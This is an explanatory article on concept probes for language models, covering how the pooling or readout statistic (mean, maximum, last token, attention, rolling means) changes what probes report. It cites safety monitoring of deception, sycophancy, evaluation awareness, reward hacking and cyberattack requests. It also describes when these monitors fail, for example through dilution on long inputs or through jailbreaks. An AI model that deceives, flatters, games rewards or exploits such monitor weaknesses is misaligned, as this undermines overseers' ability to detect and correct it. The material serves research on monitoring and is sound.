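# How the choice of readout statistic changes what concept probes say about neural networks

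## What is a concept probe, and what is its readout statistic?

A concept probe is a small statistical model that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and returns a score for a concept named in advance, such as deception, high stakes, or the sense of being tested. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the network, record the internal activity, and fit a simple function that tells the two groups apart. This does not change the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) class this as "concept-based" interpretability in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Because the researcher starts from a human concept and searches the network for something that corresponds to it, a probe can only find a concept that its maker had already thought of and could label.

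It takes several steps to get from a network's activity to the number reported in a paper or a developer's safety report. Most of these steps involve a choice, and different choices can produce different numbers from the same recordings.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Most concept probes today work on large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. The input to a transformer is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of up to several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. At each layer two components add something to each token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues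 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that comes down to

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

and call the running sum the residual stream. An activation, h(l,t), is the value of that sum at layer l for token t. A 50-token message to a 32-layer model therefore produces 1,600 activations, each a long vector. The probe's result for the message is a single number.

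### History

Researchers in language processing were already training classifiers on internal representations in 2015. A year later Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many points in image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called the direction that such a classifier finds a concept activation vector, and used it to measure how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. Safety researchers have since applied the method to language models. Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for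 help with cyberattacks, drawing on experiments by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Developers also use probes to assess their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), for example, has a section on probing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (awareness of being tested). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic now treats such work as urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may miss more. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) raises the possibility of using probe scores as a training signal, which would feed errors in the scores back into the model.

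### Two ways to build a linear probe

A linear probe gives each activation a token score,

s(l,t) = w · h(l,t) + b

where w is a vector as long as the activation, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up the results", and b is a constant. Geometrically w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Building the probe means finding w and, for some purposes, b.

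The simpler way is to subtract one class average from the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference-of-means direction, also called "mass-mean", is μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation over examples with the concept and μ₋ is the mean over examples without it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one for deception from 306 true statements. Each statement appeared twice as the start of the model's reply, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words, so that a sentence about Pluto's reclassification, for example, could still end truthfully or falsely, and used only the activations on the truncated sentence. Because its words are identical in both versions, subtraction cancels what the two share, and what remains should come from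 the instruction.

Logistic regression, the other common method, treats the score as evidence for a label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until the probabilities p match the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), difference of means uses only the two class centres, while logistic regression uses all the training activations and can separate classes that the centres alone would separate poorly.

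Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different directions, as a made-up case with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on both coordinates, but within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. Difference of means gives w = (1, 1). Logistic regression, if the classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, tends towards the difference of means divided by the variances, which is (1, 0.01). Along the difference-of-means direction, the gap between the classes is only a fifth of the spread within them, while along the logistic regression direction the gap and spread are about equal. Logistic regression classifies much better here because it nearly ignores the second coordinate, even though the concept shifts that coordinate as much as the first. If all variances were equal and the coordinates uncorrelated,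 the two directions would be the same, which is why *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) can describe difference of means as a special case of the classical method of linear discriminant analysis.

Real activations are far from that special case. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted both kinds of probe to predict whether a model would obey its system instructions or its user when the two conflict. The two probes' directions had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.069 across layers (1 means the same line, 0 a right angle), but both probes separated the classes cleanly. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) prefers difference of means for true and false statements because it classifies about as well as the other kind and intervening on its directions changes the model's outputs more.

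The constant b gets less attention. Logistic regression fits it along with w, but difference of means gives only w, so b has to be set separately. *How Language Models Choose Sides* sets b so that the cut-off falls halfway between the projected class means, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* keeps w and fits b by logistic regression. The choice of b doesn't affect how examples are ranked, but it can greatly change how many score above zero.

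### From activation to reported number

The full chain looks like this.

| Step | Formula | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | h(l,t) | the model and the text |
| Token score | s(l,t) = w(l) · h(l,t) + b(l) | how to fit w and b |
| Pooled score | S(l) = pool of s(l,t) over tokens t in a set T | which tokens count, and how to combine them |
| Example score | S = S(l*) for one selected layer l*, or the average of S(l) over several | which layer or layers |
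| Reported number | R = summary of S over all examples | AUROC, difference in means, share above a threshold |

The readout statistic is the rule that covers the last three rows, everything after the token score. Pooling is the part of it that combines tokens. Some researchers pool the activations first and score the result, and that pooling belongs to the readout statistic as well. With a linear probe and a plain average the order makes no difference to the score, because

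w · mean(h) + b = mean(w · h + b)

This identity does not hold for the maximum or for non-linear probes, such as those in which Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through an MLP before combining tokens. If researchers pool activations before fitting the probe, w also depends on the pooling rule.

Even the choice of T can matter. Chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens that do not vary with the content. Bajwa and Poesio found that these made up 53% of the tokens in an example in their high-stakes training data, and dropped them because they diluted the pooled signal. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests six rules for combining tokens, including the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and an average with learned weights.

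Each layer needs its own w and b. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best in cross-validation, which tests probes on training data held back from the fit. Bajwa and Poesio did this over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) and 20 for high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen using an early design of their probe. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model.

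The last step turns many example scores into one number. AUROC, the most common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The difference in means is 2 − 1 = 1. A threshold of 1.5 has half of the positives and half of the negatives above it, so classification at that threshold is no better than chance. Multiplying every score by ten raises the difference in means to 10 but leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

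*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on the records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to perfect. On the same data, it caught 56.8% of the positive records when the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, and 18.9% when the threshold was set for 1%. The AUROC is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether a signal exists, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms should care much more about the 18.9%.

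Kim and colleagues' zebra score is also a share above a threshold. For each zebra picture, they computed whether pushing the activation slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the network's zebra output, and reported the fraction of pictures for which it would. A picture with a tiny positive effect counts as much as one with a large effect. They mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

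Terminology varies between papers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses "linear readouts" for probes and similar tools, and "linear readout layers" for the model's own final layer, which converts an activation into a next-token prediction. Bajwa and Poesio use "readout" for the model's yes-or-no answer to a question about a transcript. They define a probe as an estimator crossed with a pooling strategy, so the pooling rule is part of the probe. "Readout statistic" is a narrower term than any of these, meaning only the rule that reduces many scores or activations to the reported number.

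### Four claims that rest on a probe score

A high score can support a claim about a text, a network, a difference between two networks, or how a network uses its information. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one does not always support the others.

The least demanding claim is that a text evokes the concept. McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as a context that indicates a model's outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. This is a property of the conversation, so a second language model could also detect it by reading the conversation, though probing the activations takes less compute. McKenzie and colleagues compare their probes with such language-model monitors. Showing that a text evokes the concept requires good labels and a low error rate on labelled texts unlike those in training, at a threshold somebody would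 use in practice. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label their data and checked a subset by hand. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the labels also come from a language model, and the evaluation leaves out any passage without a label, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model on the passages it labelled.

To claim that a network encodes a concept is to say that information about the concept is present in some part of the network. Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to ask whether such information is present. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies the question to Llama-3.3-70B, with linear probes trained on several datasets of test-like and deployment-like prompts. Accuracy on new examples is necessary to support the claim but not sufficient, because the probe may have picked up something that merely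 accompanies the concept. The claim also needs evidence against specific alternative explanations. For example, flattering replies and honest agreements both echo the user, so a sycophancy probe could be detecting the echo. Honest agreements made up 29% of the negative training examples for Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probe, but they did not measure how well the probe separates those from sycophantic replies, and they concede that its AUROC may partly measure the echo.

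A low score is even weaker evidence that a network lacks the concept. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same internal states got about 20% right. The states therefore contained information that the linear probe could not extract.

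Scores from different models are hard to compare because a w fitted to one model's activations has no meaning in another's. Bajwa and Poesio cite results from McKenzie and colleagues in which "the same probe" scores 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, and attribute the increase to scale. But only the recipe for fitting the probe is the same. The models also differ in more than size, since the 27-billion-parameter model is from Google's Gemma family and the other two are from Meta's Llama family. The scores support the claim that this recipe recovers the labels somewhat better from the larger models. Concluding that the larger models have more of the concept would require the same readout statistic throughout and some reason to think that a given score means the same thing in each model.

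Finally, the claim that the network uses the concept requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations along the direction and see whether the output changes. Kim and colleagues' zebra score bears on this claim because it measures how sensitive the output is to such changes. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card also goes beyond probing, reporting experiments that inhibit the model's representations of evaluation awareness and record the effects on its behaviour. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot justify, however accurate the probe is.

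Company publications vary in how strictly they match claims to evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a firm that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a task's reward by cheating) and probes that detect it. Such detection supports a claim about the behaviour, and perhaps about encoding, but "know" in the title suggests much more. Anthropic separated claims about encoding and behaviour in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. It wrote that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, and that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

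## How can the same activations give opposite answers?

A linear probe turns a 12-token text into 12 token scores, and a pooling rule reduces these to one number. Researchers use several reasonable pooling rules, and two of them can rank a pair of texts in opposite orders by how much of a concept each contains, even with the same network, probe direction and token scores.

### The pooling rules

In these formulas, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of a text's n tokens at one layer, h₁ to hₙ are the activations from which those scores are computed, and Σ means "add up over all tokens".

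| Pooling rule | Pooled score S |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sₜ |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Share above a threshold c | (number of tokens with sₜ > c) / n |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = e^(αsₜ) / Σ e^(αsᵤ) |
| Learned attention | Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σ e^(q·hᵤ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k neighbouring scores |

The softmax-weighted mean gives higher-scoring tokens more weight when α is positive. At α = 0 it is the plain mean. As α grows it approaches the maximum, and for large negative α it approaches the minimum. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) studied it for audio recordings, where a program scores many short frames to determine whether a sound such as a siren occurs anywhere in the clip.

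Learned attention is also a weighted mean, but its weights come from a second direction, q, which is trained along with w. If q is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the mean. If q is a multiple of w, the result is a softmax-weighted mean. Otherwise a token can score high and still get little weight. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" scored high for high stakes, but the attention weights were largest on "research" and "purposes", which scored low, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

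The maximum of rolling means needs a window length k. McKenzie and colleagues used 40 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues used 10 in a version that also weights the tokens inside each window by attention.

### Three texts in three orders

Suppose there are three made-up texts of 12 tokens each. In text A, every token scores 0.3. In text B, one token in the middle scores 2.4 and the other eleven score 0. In text C, the first eleven tokens score −0.1 and the last scores 1.0.

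| Pooling rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.01 | A, B, C |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.00 | B, C, A |
| Last token | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| Share above 0.2 | 100% | 8% | 8% | A, then B and C tied |
| Share above 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 8% | B and C tied, then A |
| Softmax-weighted mean, α = 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.14 | B, A, C |
| Softmax-weighted mean, α = 5 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.95 | B, C, A |
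| Maximum of 3-token rolling means | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.27 | B, A, C |

Each text ranks first under one of the three simplest rules. If a researcher had labelled A as containing the concept and B as not containing it, the mean would give an AUROC of 1 on this pair and the maximum would give 0.

Changing the settings within a rule can also change the ranking. Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 takes A from first to last. Raising α from 1 to 5 swaps A and C. With rolling means, B ranks above A when the window is shorter than 8 tokens and below A when it is longer.

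The table omits learned attention because its result depends on weights that the token scores don't determine. Text A gets 0.3 whatever the weights are, because each of its tokens scores 0.3 and the weights add up to 1. But B can get any value from 0 to 2.4, and C any value from −0.1 to 1.0, so an attention probe could put the three texts in any order.

Under the mean, reversing the sign of every token score reverses the order of the texts, so an honesty probe with its sign reversed is a dishonesty probe. This does not hold under the maximum. Reversing the signs there gives A −0.3, B 0 and C 0.1, so B outranks A on both the concept and its opposite. Foulds and Frank make the general point in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that when a rule makes the whole positive if one part is positive, swapping the labels changes the rule's meaning. Anyone who uses a maximum therefore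 has to decide which end of the scale to detect.

These texts are extreme by design, and on real data the rules often give much more similar results. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982 for four pooling rules applied to complete responses.

### Pooling scores or pooling activations

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring the average, because the dot product with w distributes over a sum. The order matters a great deal for the maximum, but papers call both versions "max pooling". McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum of the token scores. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) instead take the largest value in each dimension of the activation vectors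 and pass the resulting vector to a classifier.

That new vector need not resemble any token's activation. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the maximum in each dimension gives the pooled vector (1, 1). With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, both tokens score 1, so the maximum score is 1, but the pooled vector scores 2. With w = (1, −1), the tokens score 1 and −1, so the maximum score is still 1, but the pooled vector scores 0. The pooled vector's score can be higher than every token score, lower than all of them, or somewhere in between, and it can't be traced to a single token.

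Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, treat this mixing of tokens as an advantage. Their detector of false statements converts each activation into 256 learned features, takes the maximum of each feature over the tokens, and applies a linear classifier to the result, so it can combine different kinds of evidence from different tokens. They also tried pooling the raw activations first and extracting the features afterwards. With mean pooling, this changed AUROC by at most 0.2 percentage points, even though the two orders are not exactly equivalent when the features are non-linear. With max pooling, extracting the features first was better by 0.7 to 5.7 points. They suggest that taking the maximum over raw activations breaks up patterns within a token before the network can use them.

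The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues lies between the two versions. It takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adds these scores together, so the scores can come from different tokens.

### The effect of text length

If one token in an n-token text scores m and the rest score 0, the mean is m/n. Text B has a mean of 0.2 at 12 tokens, which drops to 0.02 when the text is padded with zeros to 120 tokens, while a 120-token version of A still has a mean of 0.3. Averaging also reduces random noise, but only by a factor of √n if the noise is independent between tokens. As the text grows, a lone spike therefore becomes harder to distinguish from the noise, while a small shift present on every token becomes easier to detect.

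For one kind of data the dilution is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied contrast pairs, in which the same claim ends once with "Yes" and once with "No". In most language models a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. All activations before the last are therefore identical in the two versions, and

mean(h, Yes) − mean(h, No) = (hₙ, Yes − hₙ, No) / n

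Here the mean only divides by length and adds no information beyond the last token. Median length ranged from 17–20 tokens for simple factual statements to 194–196 for film reviews. When a probe is fitted on one set and applied to the other, the differences are therefore about ten times too small or too large for its threshold. On the short statements, one type of probe classified 66% of claims as true with mean pooling and 55% with the last token. Gorbett and colleagues add that none of their paper's conclusions depends on this choice.

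The maximum has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with text length even when the text has nothing to do with the concept. If the token scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a longer text has more draws and so more chances of a high score.

| Tokens | Expected maximum | Chance that the maximum exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% |

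A threshold of 3 seems strict on short messages but would flag most long ones that don't contain the concept. A real spike of 3 stands out clearly in a 10-token text but is lower than the typical noise maximum at 1,000 tokens. Because neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, this maximum grows more slowly with text length than it would if scores were independent. It grows faster if scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution. The same arithmetic applies when researchers report the best result from many layers.

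Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems at once. They trained a linear probe with mean pooling on prompts, none of them very long, then tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks and on harmless prompts, both short and very long. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For a second detector, they trained a linear probe the same way, but at test time they took the maximum of a moving average of the token scores, in which each new score and the previous average each count for half.

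| Pooling at test time | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |

The mean and the maximum give nearly the same results on short prompts. On long prompts, the mean misses almost every attack, while the maximum catches almost all of them but raises about 27 times as many false alarms. This is partly because the thresholds came from validation data without long prompts. One MultiMax probe with 20 directions did even worse on false alarms, with a rate that rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones.

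The compromise rules respond to length too. In a softmax-weighted mean with fixed α, the many low-scoring tokens eventually outweigh the few high-scoring ones as the text gets longer. McFee and colleagues prove this for scores between 0 and 1. At α = 1, no frame in a clip of n frames can have a weight above e/(e + n − 1), which is 20% for 12 frames and 0.3% for 1,000. Text B's pooled score at α = 1 also falls with length, from 1.20 at 12 tokens to 0.24 at 100 and 0.03 at 1,000, so at some length it drops below text A's. To keep half of the weight on the spike, α would have to grow with the logarithm of the length. McFee and colleagues instead learn α during training.

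Rolling means limit the growth of the noise. The average of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so in 1,000 tokens of pure noise the expected maximum of the rolling mean is at most about 0.8, compared with 3.2 for single tokens. A run of 16 tokens that each score 1 still has a mean of 1, while a lone spike of 2.4 adds only 0.15 to the mean.

The expected share of tokens above a threshold doesn't rise with text length. If 2% of irrelevant tokens exceed the threshold, the expected share is 2% in a text of any length, although the actual share varies widely among short texts.

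The last token's score has no built-in dependence on n. But checking it repeatedly while a model is writing, and raising an alarm the first time it crosses a threshold, is in effect taking a maximum over time. The same is true of a running mean. Guan and colleagues accounted for this by setting their alarm thresholds from the highest score that each harmless response reached. These thresholds become less reliable the more those responses differ in length from the ones being monitored.

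### Where in a text the concept shows itself

Choosing a pooling rule means guessing where the evidence is. The general problem is called multi-instance learning, in which a collection has a label but its parts do not. Foulds and Frank sort the methods by their assumptions about how the parts relate to the whole. In their standard case, a collection is positive if at least one part is, as when one sentence in a long document asks for a weapon design. The maximum fits this case. In another case, a collection needs at least a set number of positive parts. The share of tokens above a threshold comes closest to this, but it is a proportion, so a text twice as long needs twice as many high-scoring tokens. In a third case, every part contributes equally, which suits the mean.

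The mean is the natural choice for a concept that is present throughout a text, such as a tone, or for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues tested the second use by building paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic and checking whether a mean-pooled score rose with that number. A maximum would work poorly here, since one strong sentence could raise it as much as five. The mean is risky for deciding whether a concept appears at all, unless the concept fills most of the text, as McFee and colleagues noted for sound events in a window of audio.

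High scores on isolated tokens can also come from vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that rules dominated by a few tokens raise false alarms on harmless discussions of biology, because specialists use the same terms as people with bad intentions. Their alternative averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the 8 highest windows, so that evidence has to be more spread out. But neighbouring windows overlap, so a single very high-scoring token raises the average of 16 of them, and all 8 of the highest windows could contain that token. During training, He and colleagues also penalise uneven scores in harmless texts.

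Last-token pooling relies on the model to carry information about the concept to the last token. *Follow the Features* (2026) points out that this is the only position that can attend to every token in the sequence, so the information can reach its activation. Whether it does depends mainly on whether it helps predict the next token. When a model has finished discussing a dangerous request and is closing with a pleasantry, information about the danger may help little with that prediction, so the last activation may not contain it.

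Some concepts fit none of these patterns. Foulds and Frank give the example of a beach, which they define as a picture with both sand and water. Sand alone is a desert, and water alone is an ocean. Because no single part is a beach, scoring each part for "beach" and taking the maximum will not detect one. If a concept in text has this structure, detecting it requires separate scores for the ingredients, or a network that has already combined them in its activations.

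Researchers also have to guess which tokens to pool, and the choice can depend on the concept. To detect deception, Bajwa and Poesio pool only the assistant's words, because the system prompt in their training data states whether the assistant is honest, and a probe could read the label from it. To detect high stakes, they pool every speaker's words, since any speaker can raise the stakes. "Last token" therefore means the end of the assistant's words for deception and the end of the whole conversation for high stakes.

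If researchers also pool during training, the guess affects the token scores too. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) explains that under a maximum only one frame per recording receives an error signal, so a detector can easily miss other occurrences of the same sound. McFee and colleagues add that scores are still close to random early in training, so the maximum selects a random frame and the outcome is unstable. Two probes trained on the same activations and labels, one with a mean and one with a maximum, can therefore learn different directions as well as summarise the token scores differently.

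## How much does pooling change results in experiments?

Changing the pooling rule made almost no difference in some experiments and made the probe useless in others. On single sentences from company reports and news, it changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it raised one AUROC from 0.35, which is worse than chance, to 0.88. The size of the effect depends largely on how long the texts are, where the evidence appears in them, and how closely the probe's training resembled its test.

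In most of these experiments, the researchers fitted a new probe for each pooling rule, so the results include pooling's effect on both the direction w and how token scores combine.

### Single sentences and complete responses

Hazenoot and colleagues used 2,000 sentences for each of three topics, which experts had labelled for environmental, social or governance content. They ran each sentence through four language models, pooled the activations at nearly every layer, fitted a linear classifier for each layer and combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression. The table gives the cross-validated accuracy for two models on two topics.

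| Topic and model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Qwen-3-8B | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Environmental, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Social, Qwen-3-8B | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Social, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |

In the reported results, the last token did best on environmental text, and the maximum did best on social and governance text. The environmental lead of 0.1 points, or about two sentences in 2,000, is too small to interpret, and the maximum did better in two of the four models. The social result is more reliable, since the maximum beat the last token in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On governance, the best max-pooled probe reached 86.4%, while the last-token probe on the same model reached 86.0%.

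The pooling rules agree here partly because the texts are short, which leaves little room for dilution. The prompt probably matters too. Each sentence sat inside a prompt that usually ended with a question about the topic and a cue such as "Final answer:". The model was therefore about to answer at the last token, where information about the topic would be useful. When Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompts for governance on three models, the last-token probe was least accurate on every model when given the bare sentence with no question. Across the seven prompts, that probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, while the mean-pooled probe's varied by only 0.6 to 2.4. The wording around the sentence affected the last-token probe's accuracy more than the choice of pooling rule did.

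Guan and colleagues found gaps of at most 0.02 AUROC between their four pooling rules on complete responses, and even these may not be due to pooling. They trained the mean and last-token probes for 200 passes through the data, but trained the rolling-mean and attention probes for one pass with a different learning rate.

### Where the evidence sits

Bajwa and Poesio varied pooling for three behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with one layer per behaviour. They fitted probes by logistic regression and by difference of means, then tested them on data unlike the training data. The high-stakes test used real conversations, the sycophancy test used claims about arithmetic, and the larger of two deception tests used role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

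| Behaviour | Fitting method | Last token | Mean | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| High stakes | Difference of means | 0.687 | 0.737 | not tested |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means | 0.879 | 0.802 | not tested |
| Deception | Logistic regression | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
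| Deception | Difference of means | 0.669 | 0.654 | not tested |

Mean pooling beat the last token by 5 to 9 points of AUROC for high stakes but lost to it by 2 to 8 points for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal to where the evidence lies. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, so every token can contribute. Their sycophantic and honest replies follow one template and usually differ only in the last content word, such as whether Bishkek is in Germany or Kyrgyzstan. Averaging mixes that word with many uninformative ones. The attention probe can learn to give that word more weight, and in one example gave it 38% of the total.

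This explanation is convincing, partly because the experiment favored mean pooling. Each layer was chosen by how well a mean-pooled probe did on it, and the last token still did better on sycophancy. But the result reflects the dataset more than sycophancy in general. If a model flatters a user over three paragraphs, the evidence is spread over many tokens, and the mean might do better.

The deception rows show that the effect of pooling also depends on the fitting method. Moving from the last token to the mean raised the logistic regression probe's AUROC by 15 points and lowered the difference-of-means probe's by 1.5. A study that used only one of these fitting methods could have recommended either pooling rule, depending on which method it used.

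The gaps are wider at low false-positive rates. On the sycophancy test, at a 1% false-positive rate, the difference-of-means probe caught 20% of sycophantic replies with the last token and 1.8% with the mean. For high stakes, on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.968 with the last token and 0.996 with learned attention. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 68% of the high-stakes prompts with the last token and 94% with learned attention.

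### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted cyberattack probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, so they designed new pooling rules. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, because so many activations had to be moved through memory.

Their probes share a basic structure. Each probe takes one activation per token from a middle layer, may transform each activation with a small MLP, computes one or more scores per token, and combines the scores into one number. In the table, hₜ is the activation of token t and yₜ is that activation after the MLP. Each "head" i has its own learned vectors vᵢ and qᵢ, and Σᵢ sums the results over heads.

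| Probe | Score for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear | (1/n) Σₜ w·hₜ |
| Moving average | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = ½(w·hₜ) + ½Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| MLP | (1/n) Σₜ MLP(hₜ), with an MLP that outputs a single number |
| Attention | Σᵢ Σₜ aᵢₜ(vᵢ·yₜ), where aᵢₜ = e^(qᵢ·yₜ) / Σᵤ e^(qᵢ·yᵤ) |
| MultiMax | Σᵢ maxₜ (vᵢ·yₜ) |
| Max of rolling means attention | the largest value of Σ aₜ(v·yₜ) / Σ aₜ in any window of 10 tokens |

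The first four designs come from earlier work and the last two are new. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. MultiMax drops the attention weights, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a short harmful passage. The rolling version keeps the attention weights but weights tokens against each other only within a short window. The table shows it with one head, although they use ten. They selected this probe, and its error was comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also gave the attention probe as a starting point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that automatically searches for better programs, and it found a design that beat the earlier ones.

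Comparing the moving-average probe with the linear probe best isolates the effect of pooling, because the two differ only in the rule applied at test time. As the previous section showed, the moving-average probe missed far fewer long attacks but raised many more false alarms on long harmless prompts. The two probes did about equally well on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs varied training data as well as better pooling, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) remained a problem even with better pooling. They also found that the results of non-linear probes vary a lot with the random numbers used to initialise them. If researchers train each design only once, a pooling rule can therefore look better just because its probe had a lucky initialisation.

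He and colleagues give weaker evidence on the effect of conversation length. They compared several pooling rules on conversations about biological and chemical weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens, and on general high-stakes conversations of about 300. The existing rules' results differed less on the short conversations. Their own method averages the eight highest-scoring windows, and they compared it with one that weights all windows by their scores, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. Their method gained 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points on three models on the chemical data, and 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3 on the short conversations. But the short conversations also had looser definitions of what counts as positive, and the new method adds a training penalty as well as a pooling rule, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either length or pooling.

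### Readings taken while the model is writing

To stop a harmful response, a monitor has to score it before it is finished. Guan and colleagues tested this by scoring responses from Qwen2.5-32B after every 32 characters and recording the first alarm. The last column gives the median position of the first alarm among the harmful responses that each probe caught.

| Pooling rule | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses with a false alarm | Position of first alarm |
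|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 14 of 172 | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25 of 172 | 26% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 91.3% | 3 of 172 | 14% |
| Learned attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 8 of 172 | 15% |

The last-token and rolling-mean probes perform almost equally well on complete responses. While a response is still being written, the last-token probe misses over four times as many harmful responses as the rolling-mean probe and raises eight times as many false alarms. The mean probe catches about as many harmful responses as the rolling-mean probe but takes twice as long, so more of a harmful response has been written by the time it raises an alarm.

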